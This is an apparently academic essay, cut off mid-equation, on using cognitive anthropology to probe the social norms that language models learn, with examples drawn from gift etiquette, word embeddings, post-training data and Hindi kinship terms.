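# Using cognitive anthropology to map the social norms in language models

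## What it means to treat culture as shared knowledge

Cognitive anthropology studies what people in a community know and how they organise that knowledge. It took shape in the United States in the 1950s, largely at Yale University, among researchers who wanted to describe customs as rigorously as linguists described grammar. Their methods draw out knowledge that people use every day but may never have put into words. Researchers now ask language models, which are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text, about manners, duties and values. They can use the older methods to work out which social norms lie behind the answers.

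In China, a host who receives a wrapped present is expected not to open it at once or in front of the giver, according to Cultural Atlas' *Chinese Culture*, a page in an online guide to national customs. Sun (2015), in *It's not just the gift, but the thought behind it*, describes a giver used to Western manners who complained because an unopened present looked to them like indifference or dislike. A researcher Sun consulted traced the custom to humility and restraint. Cultural Atlas' *Malaysian Culture* gives the same rule but a different reason: waiting spares both sides a loss of face if the present disappoints.

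A guidebook can state the rule in one line, but people who grew up with it know much more than that. Most hosts would probably act without hesitation if a guest brought cut flowers, a cake meant for the table, or a toy for the host's small child, yet struggle to state the principle. They may have learned much of this through habit. UC Davis' *Delaying Gratification* describes a comparison in which American children waited longer to open a gift than to eat, while Japanese children did the reverse, and it attributes the difference to what children in each culture are used to waiting for. The study did not look at whether the giver was present, but it is a fair example of custom shaping conduct without anyone having to recite a rule.

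### Goodenough's definition and his test

The American anthropologist Ward Goodenough gave the field its founding definition in 1957, which Boster quotes in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*. A society's culture is "whatever it is one has to know or believe" in order to act "in a manner acceptable to its members", in any role that they allow to one of themselves. Goodenough excluded things, people, behaviour and emotions from culture, and kept only the way people organise these in their minds. Boster notes that most anthropologists of the time would have agreed that culture is learned and includes belief, but that excluding behaviour and artefacts was unusual. On this definition, the host's act of setting the present aside is only evidence of the culture, which is whatever leads the host to do it and the guest to find it proper.

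The idea of culture as shared knowledge was modeled on grammar. Kirch (2015), in *Ward H. Goodenough*, recounts how Goodenough went to the Pacific islands of Truk, now Chuuk, in the late 1940s to find out whether he could write a "grammar of social behavior". He reasoned that people must learn how to behave much as they learn how to speak, and that they could learn neither without a fairly compact set of underlying principles. A linguist who studies an unwritten language cannot ask speakers for its grammar, because they have never formulated one. Instead, the linguist guesses a rule, uses it to produce an utterance, and sees whether speakers accept the result. Appell (1973), in *The Distinction Between Ethnography and Ethnology and Other Issues in Cognitive Structuralism*, quotes Goodenough as saying that the linguist keeps testing hypotheses until one fits the recorded sounds and also allows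 the linguist to make sounds that get predictable responses from others.

The same procedure works for rules about gifts. An anthropologist might guess that hosts never open a gift while the giver is in the house, then describe a host who puts flowers in water straight away and find that nobody objects. The rule then needs a condition, perhaps that it applies only when wrapping hides the contents. The anthropologist tests that condition with another case and keeps revising the rule in the same way.

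Goodenough's definition implies a test for an ethnography, the written description of a people's way of life. The ethnography should work as a rule book, and it is good enough if a reader who follows it could pass as a member of the group. Boster compares this test with Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether its conversation passes for a person's.

The definition also meant that researchers should describe a culture using its members' own categories. Charles Frake, who was at Yale in the 1950s, explained this in a 1977 talk that Cole, Dore and colleagues (2015) edited as *A Conversation on Cognitive Anthropology with Charles O. Frake*. Linguists had learned not to force new languages into the categories of Latin grammar, and Frake's circle wanted to avoid the same mistake when describing customs. Frake said that writing down what people do was not enough and that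 "you have to discover what they think they're doing."

Goodenough and another anthropologist, John Fischer, each took a census on Truk and reported different figures for where married couples lived. Both had correctly recorded who lived in each house, but they classified the households differently. Harris (1976), in *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*, describes the kind of household they disagreed about, in which a married man lived with his father, who lived with his own mother-in-law. Fischer counted the man as living with his father's kin. Goodenough counted him as living with his mother's kin, because the Trukese traditionally reckoned descent through women and the house belonged, in that sense, to the mother's side. Harris, who wanted anthropology to explain behaviour from the outside, thought Fischer's count was at least as defensible, since residence on Truk was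 changing.

Two weaknesses in the grammar analogy matter here. Appell points out that anthropologists learn people's ideas only through what they say and do, so a theory that treats behaviour as a poor reflection of ideas undermines its own evidence. (Clifford Geertz makes a separate objection, that culture is public and not in anyone's head.) Appell also doubts that social conduct is enough like speech for the analogy to hold, because conduct is less automatic and communities punish breaches of it in organised ways. People also hold explicit theories of how their own society works and use them to guide what they do. Many have a theory about hospitality, for example, while speakers seldom have one about the subjunctive.

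### Norms, schemas and cultural models

The word "norm" can mean what people commonly do (a descriptive norm) or what they think one should do (an injunctive norm), and the two can easily differ. Givi's *Social Norms in Gift Giving* uses this distinction to explain why givers and recipients disagree about which presents are good. Harris gives a clearer example from a small town in Brazil, where a number of children came to school wearing a single shoe because brothers and sisters were sharing a pair to save money. When Harris asked, children and parents agreed that two shoes were better, but an observer who hadn't asked might have concluded that one shoe was the local standard or that the children would rather go barefoot.

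Here, a social norm is a shared standard for what people should do in a situation, which members of a culture expect one another to follow. An implicit norm shapes judgement or behaviour without anyone stating it. Harris insists that a rule can be real even if people are not conscious of it, and that an investigator may infer such rules from patterns in people's judgements. The people who supply these judgements are called informants, and their answers serve as evidence about the culture. Informants usually answer questions about one cultural domain at a time, meaning a set of items that members of the culture classify together, such as kin terms or good manners.

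Test items for language models do not always keep custom and duty apart. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built a large set of such items from the Cultural Atlas. One returns to the example of the present. A guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands over a wrapped gift, and the item asks what the host *should* do. The correct option is to set the gift aside, but the norm behind it describes what people in Indonesia do with gifts. Treating the custom as a duty is probably harmless here, but it would have produced a wrong answer key in the example of the Brazilian shoes.

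The early cognitive anthropologists defined culture as everything one needs to know, but they studied only a small part of it, vocabularies. Frake, whom Boster quotes, gave a practical reason: "with verbal behavior we know how to begin". Their main tool was componential analysis, which describes a set of terms by the smallest set of features that tells them apart. Gatewood (2012), in *Cultural Models, Consensus Analysis, and the Social Organization of Knowledge*, lists the problems that had become clear by the 1970s. Other anthropologists thought the domains studied, which included firewood and kinds of beer, were trivial. Practitioners found that feature lists worked well for small closed sets such as pronouns but badly for illnesses or religious beliefs. They also found that several analyses could fit the same words equally well, and that the method couldn't show which one people actually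 used.

Researchers responded partly by giving sorting and listing tasks to samples of informants, where earlier studies had generalised from a few. From the 1980s on, they also changed the unit of description to cultural schemas and models. A cultural schema is a learned, shared pattern of associations that fills in what is expected in a kind of situation. Someone with the right schema who hears about a guest, a host and a wrapped parcel will fill in the thanks, the setting aside and the later opening without working through a list of features. A cultural model is a larger structure made of schemas. Hospitality might be one, with schemas for gifts, seating and second helpings. Gatewood reports that the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade proposed three criteria for a cultural model in 1995: it contains too many schemas to fit into short-term memory at once, stays mostly implicit, and takes a long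 time to learn or alter. Strauss and Quinn (1997), in *A Cognitive Theory of Cultural Meaning*, tied this account to connectionist, or neural-network, theories of mind, in which knowledge builds up from repeated experience, and applied it to American ideas of marriage and success. Naomi Quinn later called the move to cultural models a paradigm shift in the title of a chapter for Kronenfeld, Bennardo and colleagues (2011), *A Companion to Cognitive Anthropology*.

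It remained unclear how much of this knowledge members of a culture share. Appell records that by 1967 Goodenough himself held that people do not necessarily agree on what their words mean and "merely have the illusion that they do". They do share a pattern of usage. Gatewood treats sharing as a matter of degree and adds that few studies of cultural models measure how much individuals differ.

### The language model as informant

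A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a stretch of writing, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Repeated over an enormous collection of text, this leaves the model with many regularities from the writing of many populations, including guidebooks by outsiders and quarrels about wedding lists. Appell's remark about people's theories of their own society applies fairly strongly here, because text is full of what people say about their customs and presumably contains less about customs that nobody thinks worth mentioning.

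In post-training, developers then train the model further, commonly on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own replies, and this shapes how it responds to users. An answer about presents therefore reflects both the original text and the developers' choices, and the answer alone does not show which is responsible.

A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and a persona prompt tells the model to answer as a member of a named group or country. The model produces probabilities for the first token of its reply, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Suppose the reply is a single word, and the model gives "later" a probability of 0.7 and "now" 0.3. At temperature 1, a sampling setting that leaves the probabilities unchanged, thirty runs will give about 21 answers of "later", though anything from 16 to 26 would be unremarkable. At temperature 0.5, the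 software squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which raises "later" to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. Deterministic decoding always takes the most probable token, so all thirty runs give "later". In a longer reply, each chosen token affects the ones after it, so a small early difference can lead to different advice.

A model has a distribution of answers to a question, and the researcher decides how much of it to look at. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) ran every question thirty times at temperature 1 to capture the spread. Arif and colleagues used deterministic decoding, which is easier to reproduce but makes a model that splits 51 to 49 between two answers look the same as one that is nearly certain.

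When researchers apply these anthropological methods to a language model, each informant is one run of the model under a given prompt and settings. Because thirty runs are not equivalent to thirty people, a 70–30 split in their answers is hard to interpret. It might reflect a division among the people who wrote the training text, a mixture of two countries' conventions, or ambiguity in the question.

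### Three standards of success

A researcher might question a model about presents and write down the rule that a host sets wrapped gifts aside unless the giver urges the host to open them. At a minimum, this rule should predict the model's answers, including answers to questions the researcher didn't use to write it.

A stricter standard is that the rule match how the model represents the domain. Anthropologists call this psychological reality when the informants are people. A rule can predict answers correctly without meeting this standard, because different rules can give the same answers. Goodenough came to accept this about his analysis of Lapp kinship terms, which he explicitly offered as an account of correct usage, not of how individual Lapps think. Harris argued that only success in predicting informants' judgements can measure a rule's psychological reality, and that two rules that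 predict equally well are equally real. The anthropologist Anthony Wallace, whom Appell cites, wanted independent evidence of which distinctions people use. Such evidence is hard to get for people, and Harris's position has some appeal as a way to avoid endless argument. It is less attractive for language models, because researchers can examine and alter a model's internal states while it answers.

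The remaining standard is that the rule must predict what the model does in a task, for instance when a user asks it to plan a birthday party without mentioning norms. Harris denied that anyone can accurately predict people's behaviour from their rules, and the one-shoed children are a reason to take him seriously. Arif and colleagues similarly worry that a language model may encode a norm without relying on it.

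Goodenough's own test, acceptable performance, differs from all of these. A description passes if someone who followed it would satisfy the members of the culture, regardless of what goes on inside the members' heads. The test therefore needs members as judges. If a model answers under an Indonesian persona prompt, Indonesians can say whether the conduct it recommends would be acceptable. When the prompt gives no persona, there is no obvious community to judge the answer, and the researcher has to choose one.

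## How cultural schemas could be learned from text

A language model has never been a guest or a host, so most of its information about presents must come from text. Before language models were good enough to be worth questioning, anthropologists and sociologists had partly worked out how text could supply something like a cultural schema.

### Schemas as connection strengths

Strauss and Quinn took their idea of a schema from connectionism, the branch of cognitive science that models the mind as a network of simple units joined by links of varying strength. *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, by Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, describes thought in terms of the activity of such units. In their account, a schema is the tendency of strongly linked units to activate one another, rather than a separately stored item.

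When a child sees hosts put wrapped presents aside, each visit strengthens the link the child makes between a present and putting it aside. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic account of learning in psychology, the link moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 (complete expectation) when the host puts the present aside, and towards 0 when the host doesn't. If the fraction is a tenth and the link starts at 0, it reaches 0.1 after one visit, 0.19 after two and about 0.65 after ten. If the next host tears the paper off at once, it falls only to about 0.59. This fits Strauss and Quinn's view that cultural meanings are neither fixed nor under constant revision.

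The child never stores a sentence about what hosts do. When asked for the rule, the child, or later the adult, has to compose one on the spot, and it may be a poor one. The network also handles cases that a stated rule has to list as exceptions. An open gift bag partly resembles both a wrapped parcel and a bunch of flowers, so it produces a weaker expectation and the host hesitates.

Strauss and Quinn present this account in the chapter *Schema theory and connectionism* (1998), where they describe two beer commercials. One shows well-mannered people of about thirty at a party, and the other shows potbellied lumberjacks joking loudly. Strauss and Quinn expect readers to assume that the party-goers went to college, that their beer costs more and that the lumberjacks are men, possibly in flannel shirts. None of this is in the description. Readers who make the same guesses do so because similar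 social experiences have built similar links in them.

### A network that reads the newspaper

If repeated experience is enough to learn schemas, a machine repeatedly exposed to text should learn some too. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster (2020) made this argument in *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning*, using word2vec, a small neural network from 2013. They wanted to explain how public culture, such as newspaper articles, becomes private culture, the associations in a reader's mind. Their test case was what Americans associate with body weight.

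Word2vec begins by giving every word in its vocabulary a random list of numbers, called a vector or word embedding. It then works through the text, guessing one word at a time from the words around it. Given "obesity is ? for health", it averages the vectors of the four visible words and compares the result with a second vector that it keeps for each word in the vocabulary. The comparison gives each candidate word *w* a score *s*, and the network turns the scores into probabilities:

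$$P(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')}}$$

If the vocabulary contained only "bad", "good" and "cheap", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When the missing word turns out to be "bad", the network adjusts its numbers slightly to make that word more probable in similar contexts. After many adjustments, words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Researchers usually measure this similarity with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

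Arseniev-Koehler and Foster give several reasons to treat this as a model of how people learn schemas. Word2vec learns from one snippet of text at a time, whereas some older methods needed a complete table of word counts first. It represents each word's meaning with hundreds of numbers, each of which also helps represent other words. It learns by filling in blanks, much as people use schemas to fill in missing information, and its method of correcting errors is a general form of the Rescorla–Wagner rule. They limit the comparison with brains because their network has a few hundred artificial neurons and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

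They trained it on 103,581 *New York Times* articles from 1980 to 2016 that contained words such as "obese", "diet" or "fat". To find gendered meanings, they averaged the vectors of a set of feminine words and subtracted the average for a set of masculine ones. The result was a direction running from masculine to feminine, and the cosine between that direction and any other word's vector showed whether the word was more masculine or feminine in meaning. They built directions for morality, health and social class in the same way. They tested each direction on new words that clearly belonged on one side, such as "goddess" for gender, and it put 92 to 98% of them on the correct side. They also trained 25 more models on random selections of the articles and called a result robust only if it appeared in all 25.

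In the model, nearly all the words for heaviness leaned feminine, immoral, unhealthy and lower-class. Among the words for thinness, "slender" leaned moral, healthy and upper-class, while "skinny" leaned immoral and unhealthy. Words for eating disorders leaned lower-class, as "obese" did, although earlier research had found that news reports link anorexia with high status. The directions for health and morality had a cosine of 0.55, so the two kinds of judgement largely went together in these articles.

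This is good evidence that a learner with no body and no upbringing can get such associations from a newspaper just by predicting words, but weaker evidence that people get them that way. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster did not compare the model's associations about weight with those of readers, and relied on earlier findings that embeddings match human associations in general. They also chose the four directions in advance, so the test was unlikely to reveal a dimension that nobody had thought of.

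An association also captures much less than a social norm does. "Obese" had a cosine of 0.80 with "overweight", but it also had one of 0.65 with "underweight", because opposites appear in similar contexts. "Polite" and "rude" presumably do too, and anyone mapping norms needs to tell them apart. The subtraction method recovers the contrast, but it only gives each word a score, which can't express a rule such as that a host should wait unless the guest insists.

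### Class as a direction, and what came later

Sociologists were already using the subtraction method to study class, which they usually treat as a mixture of money, education, occupation and taste. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans built a direction for class from pairs of opposites such as rich and poor, built others from different pairs, and measured the angles between them. They found that over the twentieth century class came to be associated less with good looks and elegance and more with schooling and jobs.

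An earlier version of the paper, *The Geometry of Culture* (2018), also compares American with British text from 1890 to 1910. In the British text, the word pair most closely tied to class was "bare" and "covered", with a cosine of −0.255. Even this tie was modest, since the angle was about 105° and unrelated directions would be near 90°. In the American text, "cotton" had a strong connotation of affluence. An embedding can only reflect the connections that writers make, and writers presumably connected cotton more with the people who grew rich from it than with the people who picked it.

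*Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation* lists what sociologists later measured with embeddings, including stereotypes, moral classifications and the boundaries people draw between groups. Other researchers applied embeddings to kin terms. These methods are now dated. Word2vec has a single vector for "fat", whether the word describes a person or an ingredient, and the nutritional sense dominated in the *Times* articles. Current language models compute a new vector for each word in its context. They also write whole replies, so a researcher can ask them about the guest who insists.

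Underwood (2021), in *Mapping the latent spaces of culture*, argued early on that researchers should approach neural language models as models of culture. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (2024) applies linguistic anthropology to Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot from 2023, and concludes that the model behind it appears to have learned cultural aspects of conversation such as politeness. These go well beyond the associations of single words, and they are harder to trace to a source because nobody can read all of a large model's training text, as one could in principle read 103,581 articles.

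### What text leaves out

Schema theory helps explain why people seldom write down customs that everyone takes for granted. Writers omit details that readers will fill in from their own schemas, such as the lumberjacks' shirts.

An unstated norm can still affect wording. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster give the example of "programmer": if masculine pronouns keep appearing near the word in articles, the network learns to predict them there, though no writer states that programmers are men. A model could learn a norm about opening presents in the same way, if narrators say nothing when a host puts a parcel on the side table but remark on it when a host rips one open. But some norms probably affect neither the words people choose nor the events they report. How long to hesitate before accepting a second helping may be one of them, and a model trained only on text has little chance of learning it.

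People learn other practices, such as how deeply to bow or what tone makes a refusal polite, by watching and being corrected. Text describes these practices, which is enough for advising a traveller but not for judging whether a particular bow was deep enough. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster acknowledge that their network did not learn from television, advertisements, songs or radio, and that people may rely on their senses more for learning concrete concepts than abstract ones. Many newer models also train on images and sound, which should help, though few people film an ordinary visit from start to finish.

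Web text also underrepresents people who write little or whose writing never goes online. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the cultural content of about 860,000 documents from CulturaX, a collection of web text for training models. The fifty places that came up most often in that content included only one African and one South American country. The sample included up to 10,000 documents for each language other than English, so languages with little text online had more weight than they do in the full collection, where the geographic imbalance is presumably worse.

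Comparisons within one language avoid that complication. Among Spanish-language documents with cultural content tied to a place, 31.5% concerned Spain and 13.5% Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice Spain's population.

### What post-training changes

Sahu and colleagues, who did most of their work at Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, then labeled data from the later stages of training. They found explicit cultural content in 65% of the CulturaX documents but only 12% of Dolci Instruct, a collection of instructions and replies for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. The share was 18% in UltraFeedback, which contains ratings of replies, and 0.8% in OpenThoughts, a set of reasoning problems. They call this narrowing a "culture funnel".

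They describe the cultural share as falling at each stage, but in their figures it is larger for the ratings data than for the instructions. Subject matter seems to explain this. Mathematical problems seldom mention a custom, and mathematics makes up 42% of the Dolci instructions they labelled but only 4% of the UltraFeedback ratings data. Within the humanities and arts, the share does fall, from 88% of web documents to 49% of instructions and 36% of the ratings data.

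The comparison between web text and post-training data is not quite fair, because the labelling model was given whole web documents but only the user's side of the post-training examples, which will often be shorter and leave less room to mention anything cultural. This can't explain the whole gap, since the Aya Dataset and PRISM, two smaller post-training collections that multilingual communities helped to write, scored 68% and 50% on prompts alone. The labels are also rough. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on English items was only 0.32 among human annotators and 0.27 between the model and the annotators' majority view. I trust the large gap between web text and ordinary post-training data much more than the exact percentages.

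The funnel also concerns explicit mentions of culture. A reply that praises the question, softens its advice and suggests seeing a professional follows norms about how to treat a stranger, but labels on the user's prompt would not capture those norms. Post-training may well reduce a model's exposure to other people's manners while training it heavily in one particular set. Most of the cultural material that remains is factual, such as facts about food and holidays. Cohere's *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives this as one reason models do better on cultural trivia than on implicit norms.

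A model may keep what it learned earlier even when little of the later training data is cultural, and Sahu and colleagues say they do not know how much it forgets. One of their experiments suggests that part of the problem is accessing what was learned. They fine-tuned two versions of a small model on the same examples, adding labels for culture, place, topic and so on for the second version. The first scored 65.4% on NormAd, a test of social norms in different countries, and the second scored 73.4%. Because the examples were the same, the first version had probably failed to use some of the information in them, although the labels came from a larger model and carried some information of their own. Training an already fine-tuned model further on only the culturally labelled examples added just 0.2 points.

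Fine-tuning examples also seem to matter more for a model's values than the ratings that follow. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning sets these values and that later training on preferred and rejected replies usually changes them little, because both kinds of reply in the common datasets express similar values. With artificial data in which the two differed sharply, the later training could override the earlier values.

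Post-training also shifts different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares how open models weigh cultural norms against personal preferences before and after instruction tuning. Llama moved furthest towards allowing the preference and Qwen moved slightly that way, while DeepSeek and especially Mistral moved towards following the norm. When developers also release the version of a model from before post-training, an anthropologist can ask both versions the same questions and see which answers changed.

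### Public meaning and private knowledge

The discussion so far has followed Goodenough in treating culture as something a learner carries inside. Geertz rejected that idea in his 1973 essay "Thick Description," which criticizes Goodenough's definition by name. He argued that culture consists of meanings people act out in front of one another. He compared it to a Beethoven quartet, which is not the same thing as its score, the players' skills or anyone's understanding of it, even though a performance needs skilled players. When a host sets a present aside, for example, everyone in the room can see the gesture and take it as modesty, and a description of the host's memory would miss that shared meaning.

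Cognitive critics found Geertz's view of culture unclear. *Who Owns Culture* (2013) objects that he calls culture "ideational" but denies, on vague grounds, that it exists in anyone's head. Strauss and Quinn were more conciliatory. In *Anthropological resistance* (1998), another chapter of their book, they argue that their theory is compatible with a reasonable version of the claim that meaning is public. Public signs matter, but people need schemas to interpret them. Everyone who watches the beer commercial sees the same lumberjacks, but a viewer who didn't know the American stereotype would guess different things about them.

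A model trained only on public text seems to partly support Geertz. Everything it picked up about hospitality was on pages anyone could have read, but what it picked up also depended on how it learned. Arseniev-Koehler and Foster tried four versions of word2vec on the same articles, and these completed between 71 and 90% of a set of analogies about family words. Different learners can therefore form different private versions of the same public record, much as Strauss and Quinn's theory would predict. The models are less useful for settling Geertz's stronger point, that meaning exists in dealings between people who can hold one another to it, because they took no part in the many dealings recorded in their training text.

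Chang (2026), in *Language Models as Measurement Apparatus for Culture*, raises the related difficulty that a language model used to measure culture has already absorbed much of the cultural material it is meant to measure. Chang uses the philosopher and physicist Karen Barad's term "agential cut" for the line between an instrument and the thing it measures. Researchers draw that line when they choose a model, its data, the labels and the scoring, and Chang argues that these choices help create the cultural reality the study reports.

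*Generating units of cultural analysis with large language models* (Syme, Motos and Placek, 2026), for example, used GPT-4 to turn ethnographic texts about ritual fasting in 56 societies into yes-or-no data. GPT-4 may have been trained on text about some of those societies, so its answers could reflect that text as well as the passage it was given. Checking the output against human work, as Syme and colleagues did, will catch many errors but not assumptions that the model shares with the people who did that work. The funnel figures may have the same problem, because Cohere's own Command A model classified which material was cultural. It may have failed to label some customs as cultural because they were so common in its training text.

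When the model is the informant, the researcher wants to study what it has absorbed. Problems arise if a model also writes the questions or grades the answers. An Indonesian judge might notice that no Indonesian would think to ask a particular question about wrapped presents, but a second model trained on much the same text is less likely to notice.

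## Componential analysis, from kinship terms to language models

Cognitive anthropologists developed their first formal method largely on kin terms. An analyst can write down any family relation as a chain of parents, siblings and marriages and then ask informants which word covers it, but there is no equally exact way to describe manners. This exactness also makes kin terms convenient for testing language models, because native speakers can usually say which word is right.

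Goodenough and another American anthropologist, Floyd Lounsbury, developed componential analysis independently and published it in the same year, 1956, each using kin terms as his material. They took the idea from linguists, who describe the sounds of a language by the features that separate them. The procedure comes down to five steps:

1. Collect the terms in one domain, for example everything people call their relatives.
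2. List the relatives that each term covers.
3. Compare the lists to see how the terms contrast, looking for pairs that differ in a single respect.
4. Choose the smallest set of features that keeps every term apart from every other.
5. Write a definition of each term as a combination of features, and try it on relatives who weren't on the original lists.

In the encyclopedia entry *Componential Analysis*, Goodenough analyzes the English word "uncle". Uncles include the parents' brothers and half-brothers and the husbands of the parents' sisters and half-sisters. Goodenough replaces this list with five features. An uncle is male, is two degrees of kinship from the speaker, belongs to a senior generation, is not a direct ancestor, and has no marriage tie to the speaker outside that senior generation. Changing any one feature calls for a different word. A change of sex gives "aunt", a more distant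 relation gives "great-uncle", a direct ancestor is a "grandfather", a junior generation gives "nephew", and a marriage tie outside the senior generation gives "wife's uncle".

Lounsbury insisted on joining the features with "and". A definition that joined them with "or" would only repeat the list. *Kinship Terminology As A Deictic System*, Horsten's thesis on a century of kinship studies, quotes Lounsbury's view that allowing such definitions would leave "no motivation for analysis in the first place".

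The method leaves out much of what people ordinarily call the meaning of a word. Goodenough separates what a term signifies, which is the set of conditions for applying it, from what it brings to mind. "Uncle" may suggest birthday money, but a man who never sends any is still an uncle. Analysts also set aside metaphors and courtesy uses, such as "uncle" for a friend of the family. Some critics found this circular, because the analyst decides in advance which uses belong to the domain.

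Even so, the results can be surprising. On the Fijian island of Moala, people use one word, *tamaqu*, for a father and a father's brother, and another, *vugoqu*, for a mother's brother and a father's sister. Moala isn't divided into two intermarrying halves, which is how anthropologists often explained such systems. Goodenough found that he could distinguish the two kinds of relative by whether the number of sex differences between siblings along the family chain was even or odd. A father and his brother are the same sex, so the count is zero, which is even. A mother and her brother differ, so the count is one, which is odd. Marriages in the youngest generation also count. Nobody has to count along a whole chain, because an even relative of one's even relative is even, and so is an odd relative of one's odd relative. Goodenough worked this out from another anthropologist's published lists,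 which could not show whether any Moalan thinks in odds and evens.

### Hindi words for an uncle

*Recognized but Not Produced* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) tested language models on kin terms in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. Its word list includes the Hindi terms *tau* for a father's elder brother, *chacha* for a father's younger brother and *mama* for a mother's brother, all of whom English speakers call "uncle".

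*Tau* and *chacha* both mean a brother of the speaker's father, but a *tau* is older than the father and a *chacha* is younger. *Mama* means a brother of the speaker's mother, whether he is older or younger than her.

| Term | Relatives covered | Linking parent | Age relative to that parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *tau* | father's elder brother | father | older |
| *chacha* | father's younger brother | father | younger |
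| *mama* | mother's brother | mother | either |
| "uncle" | all three | either | either |

A feature with two values can separate only two groups, so three terms need at least two such features. The men also share their sex and generation, but these features don't distinguish any terms until the analyst adds one like *bua*, a father's sister. English speakers also use "uncle" for the husbands of the parents' sisters, who are called *phupha* on the father's side and *mausa* on the mother's. Including these terms requires a third feature, whether the man is a relative by blood or by marriage.

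Three two-valued features allow eight combinations, but Hindi has only five terms here because relative age matters only for the father's brothers. Goodenough reports similar unevenness in all the kinship systems analysed up to then. The Hanunóo of the Philippines, by contrast, have eight pronouns, one for each combination of three features: whether the group includes the speaker, whether it includes the hearer, and whether it is minimal in size. Boster calls this set the most perfect example of the method. He explains that such sets are rare because a language would need 64 words to name every combination of six two-valued features, but only 12 to name the feature values separately.

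For the Hindi terms, the analyst would next ask speakers whether *tau* applies to new cases, perhaps a father's older male cousin. If they accept it, the analyst needs to widen the definition. Goodenough recommended the same cycle of guessing and checking for rules of conduct.

### Too many correct answers

The table separates the Hindi terms by linking parent and then by age. An analyst could instead first ask whether the man is the father's elder brother, which sets *tau* apart, and then separate *chacha* from *mama* by linking parent. Both analyses give every relative the right word, but in the table *tau* and *chacha* share a feature value and *chacha* and *mama* share none. In the alternative, *chacha* and *mama* share one, because neither is the father's elder brother.

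A third analysis could begin with *chacha*. There are 3 ways to divide a set of three terms in two repeatedly until each term stands alone. There are 15 ways for four terms, 105 for five, and more than 200 trillion for fifteen.

In 1964 the anthropologist Robbins Burling wrote a short paper on this problem, asking whether componential analysis was "God's Truth or Hocus-Pocus". Others had noticed that alternative solutions exist, but Burling complained that nobody had considered how many there could be. The number grows further if the analyst allows features with more than two values, redundant features, combinations that no word fills, or words with several meanings. Burling concluded that an analysis can supply rules that predict which word people use, and can expose gaps in the data. But he considered it an "illusory goal" to show how speakers decide.

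Anthropologists disagreed about how to classify English kin terms. In 1960, Anthony Wallace and John Atkins analysed fifteen terms by sex, generation and a feature with three values: lineal for the speaker's ancestors and descendants, co-lineal for relatives such as siblings, uncles and nephews, and ab-lineal for cousins. Four years later, Kimball Romney and Roy D'Andrade used only two categories, direct and collateral, with a boundary that matched neither of the earlier ones.

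| Term | Wallace and Atkins | Romney and D'Andrade |
|---|---|---|
| father | lineal | direct |
| brother | co-lineal | direct |
| uncle | co-lineal | collateral |
| cousin | ab-lineal | collateral |

Either column, combined with generation and sex, is enough to tell these terms apart. But one column groups a brother with the uncle, and the other groups him with the father. By 1965 Goodenough, who was his own informant for English, had come to reject Wallace and Atkins's version because it separated brothers and sisters from the rest of the immediate family. Both versions predict the words equally well, so his objection rested on an intuition about which relatives belong together.

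Wallace and Atkins had anticipated the difficulty. They called a definition structurally real if it predicts usage, whether or not it is psychologically real. They believed researchers could achieve structural reality but only approximate psychological reality, with the help of sorting tasks and hypothetical questions.

Burling's critics attacked his arithmetic more successfully than his main conclusion. The linguistic anthropologist Dell Hymes replied that the huge total matters only if every solution is equally likely. An analyst who discovers which questions members of the culture ask when they classify relatives can discard most of the candidates. Burling accepted that his calculations applied to the sorting of terms. Discovering these questions helps in the Hindi case if speakers regularly ask whose brother a man is, but a question that people ask aloud isn't necessarily the one that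 guides their choice of word. Goodenough observed that alternative analyses of a kinship system usually agree on the broadest divisions and differ on the finer ones, so the uncertainty is narrower than the raw count suggests.

Wallace insisted on psychological reality because he saw little point in an account of meaning that was not the users' own. He agreed that no test would narrow the competing analyses to one, but thought tests could expose features that belonged only to the analyst. Romney and D'Andrade tried this by asking people which of three relatives was the odd one out, and the answers favoured their own analysis. The Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition (1978), in *Cognition as a Residual Category in Anthropology*, welcomed the better-controlled tasks but doubted that they revealed any process of thought. It quoted D'Andrade's admission that scaling such judgements shows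 what people believe and not "how people go about believing".

Despite these doubts, Goddard (2009), in *Componential analysis*, still describes the method as often intended to represent speakers' psychological reality. To keep this aim viable, Wierzbicka (1987), in *Kinship semantics*, proposed writing definitions only with lexical universals, concepts for which every language has a word. Analysts would then no longer attribute technical English terms like "co-lineal" to speakers, and would have considerably fewer definitions to choose from. This would still leave open whether speakers use the definitions that remain.

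Kronenfeld (2006), in *Issues in the Classification of Kinship Terminologies*, argues that some rival analyses of kinship terms were never competing, because one may aim to define the terms and another to explain how people use them in thought and action. Among Fanti speakers in West Africa, *egya*, which they translate as "father", correctly covers a father's mother's sister's son. But when they talk about an *egya*, they have in mind the man who fathered them and married their mother, and they treat him differently from the others. A feature definition gives both men the same status. A language model may well learn the central case much better than the distant one, since people presumably write about their fathers far more often than about their fathers' cousins.

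Researchers have also looked for a better measure of economy than a count of features. Charles Kemp and Terry Regier counted the fewest logical rules that would generate a kinship system, and weighed that complexity against how well the words tell relatives apart. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, replaced the count with a measure from information theory. They define complexity *C* as the average amount of information that a word carries about which relative the speaker means. If *H* is the listener's uncertainty before hearing the word, the information lost in communication, *L*, cannot be less than what remains:

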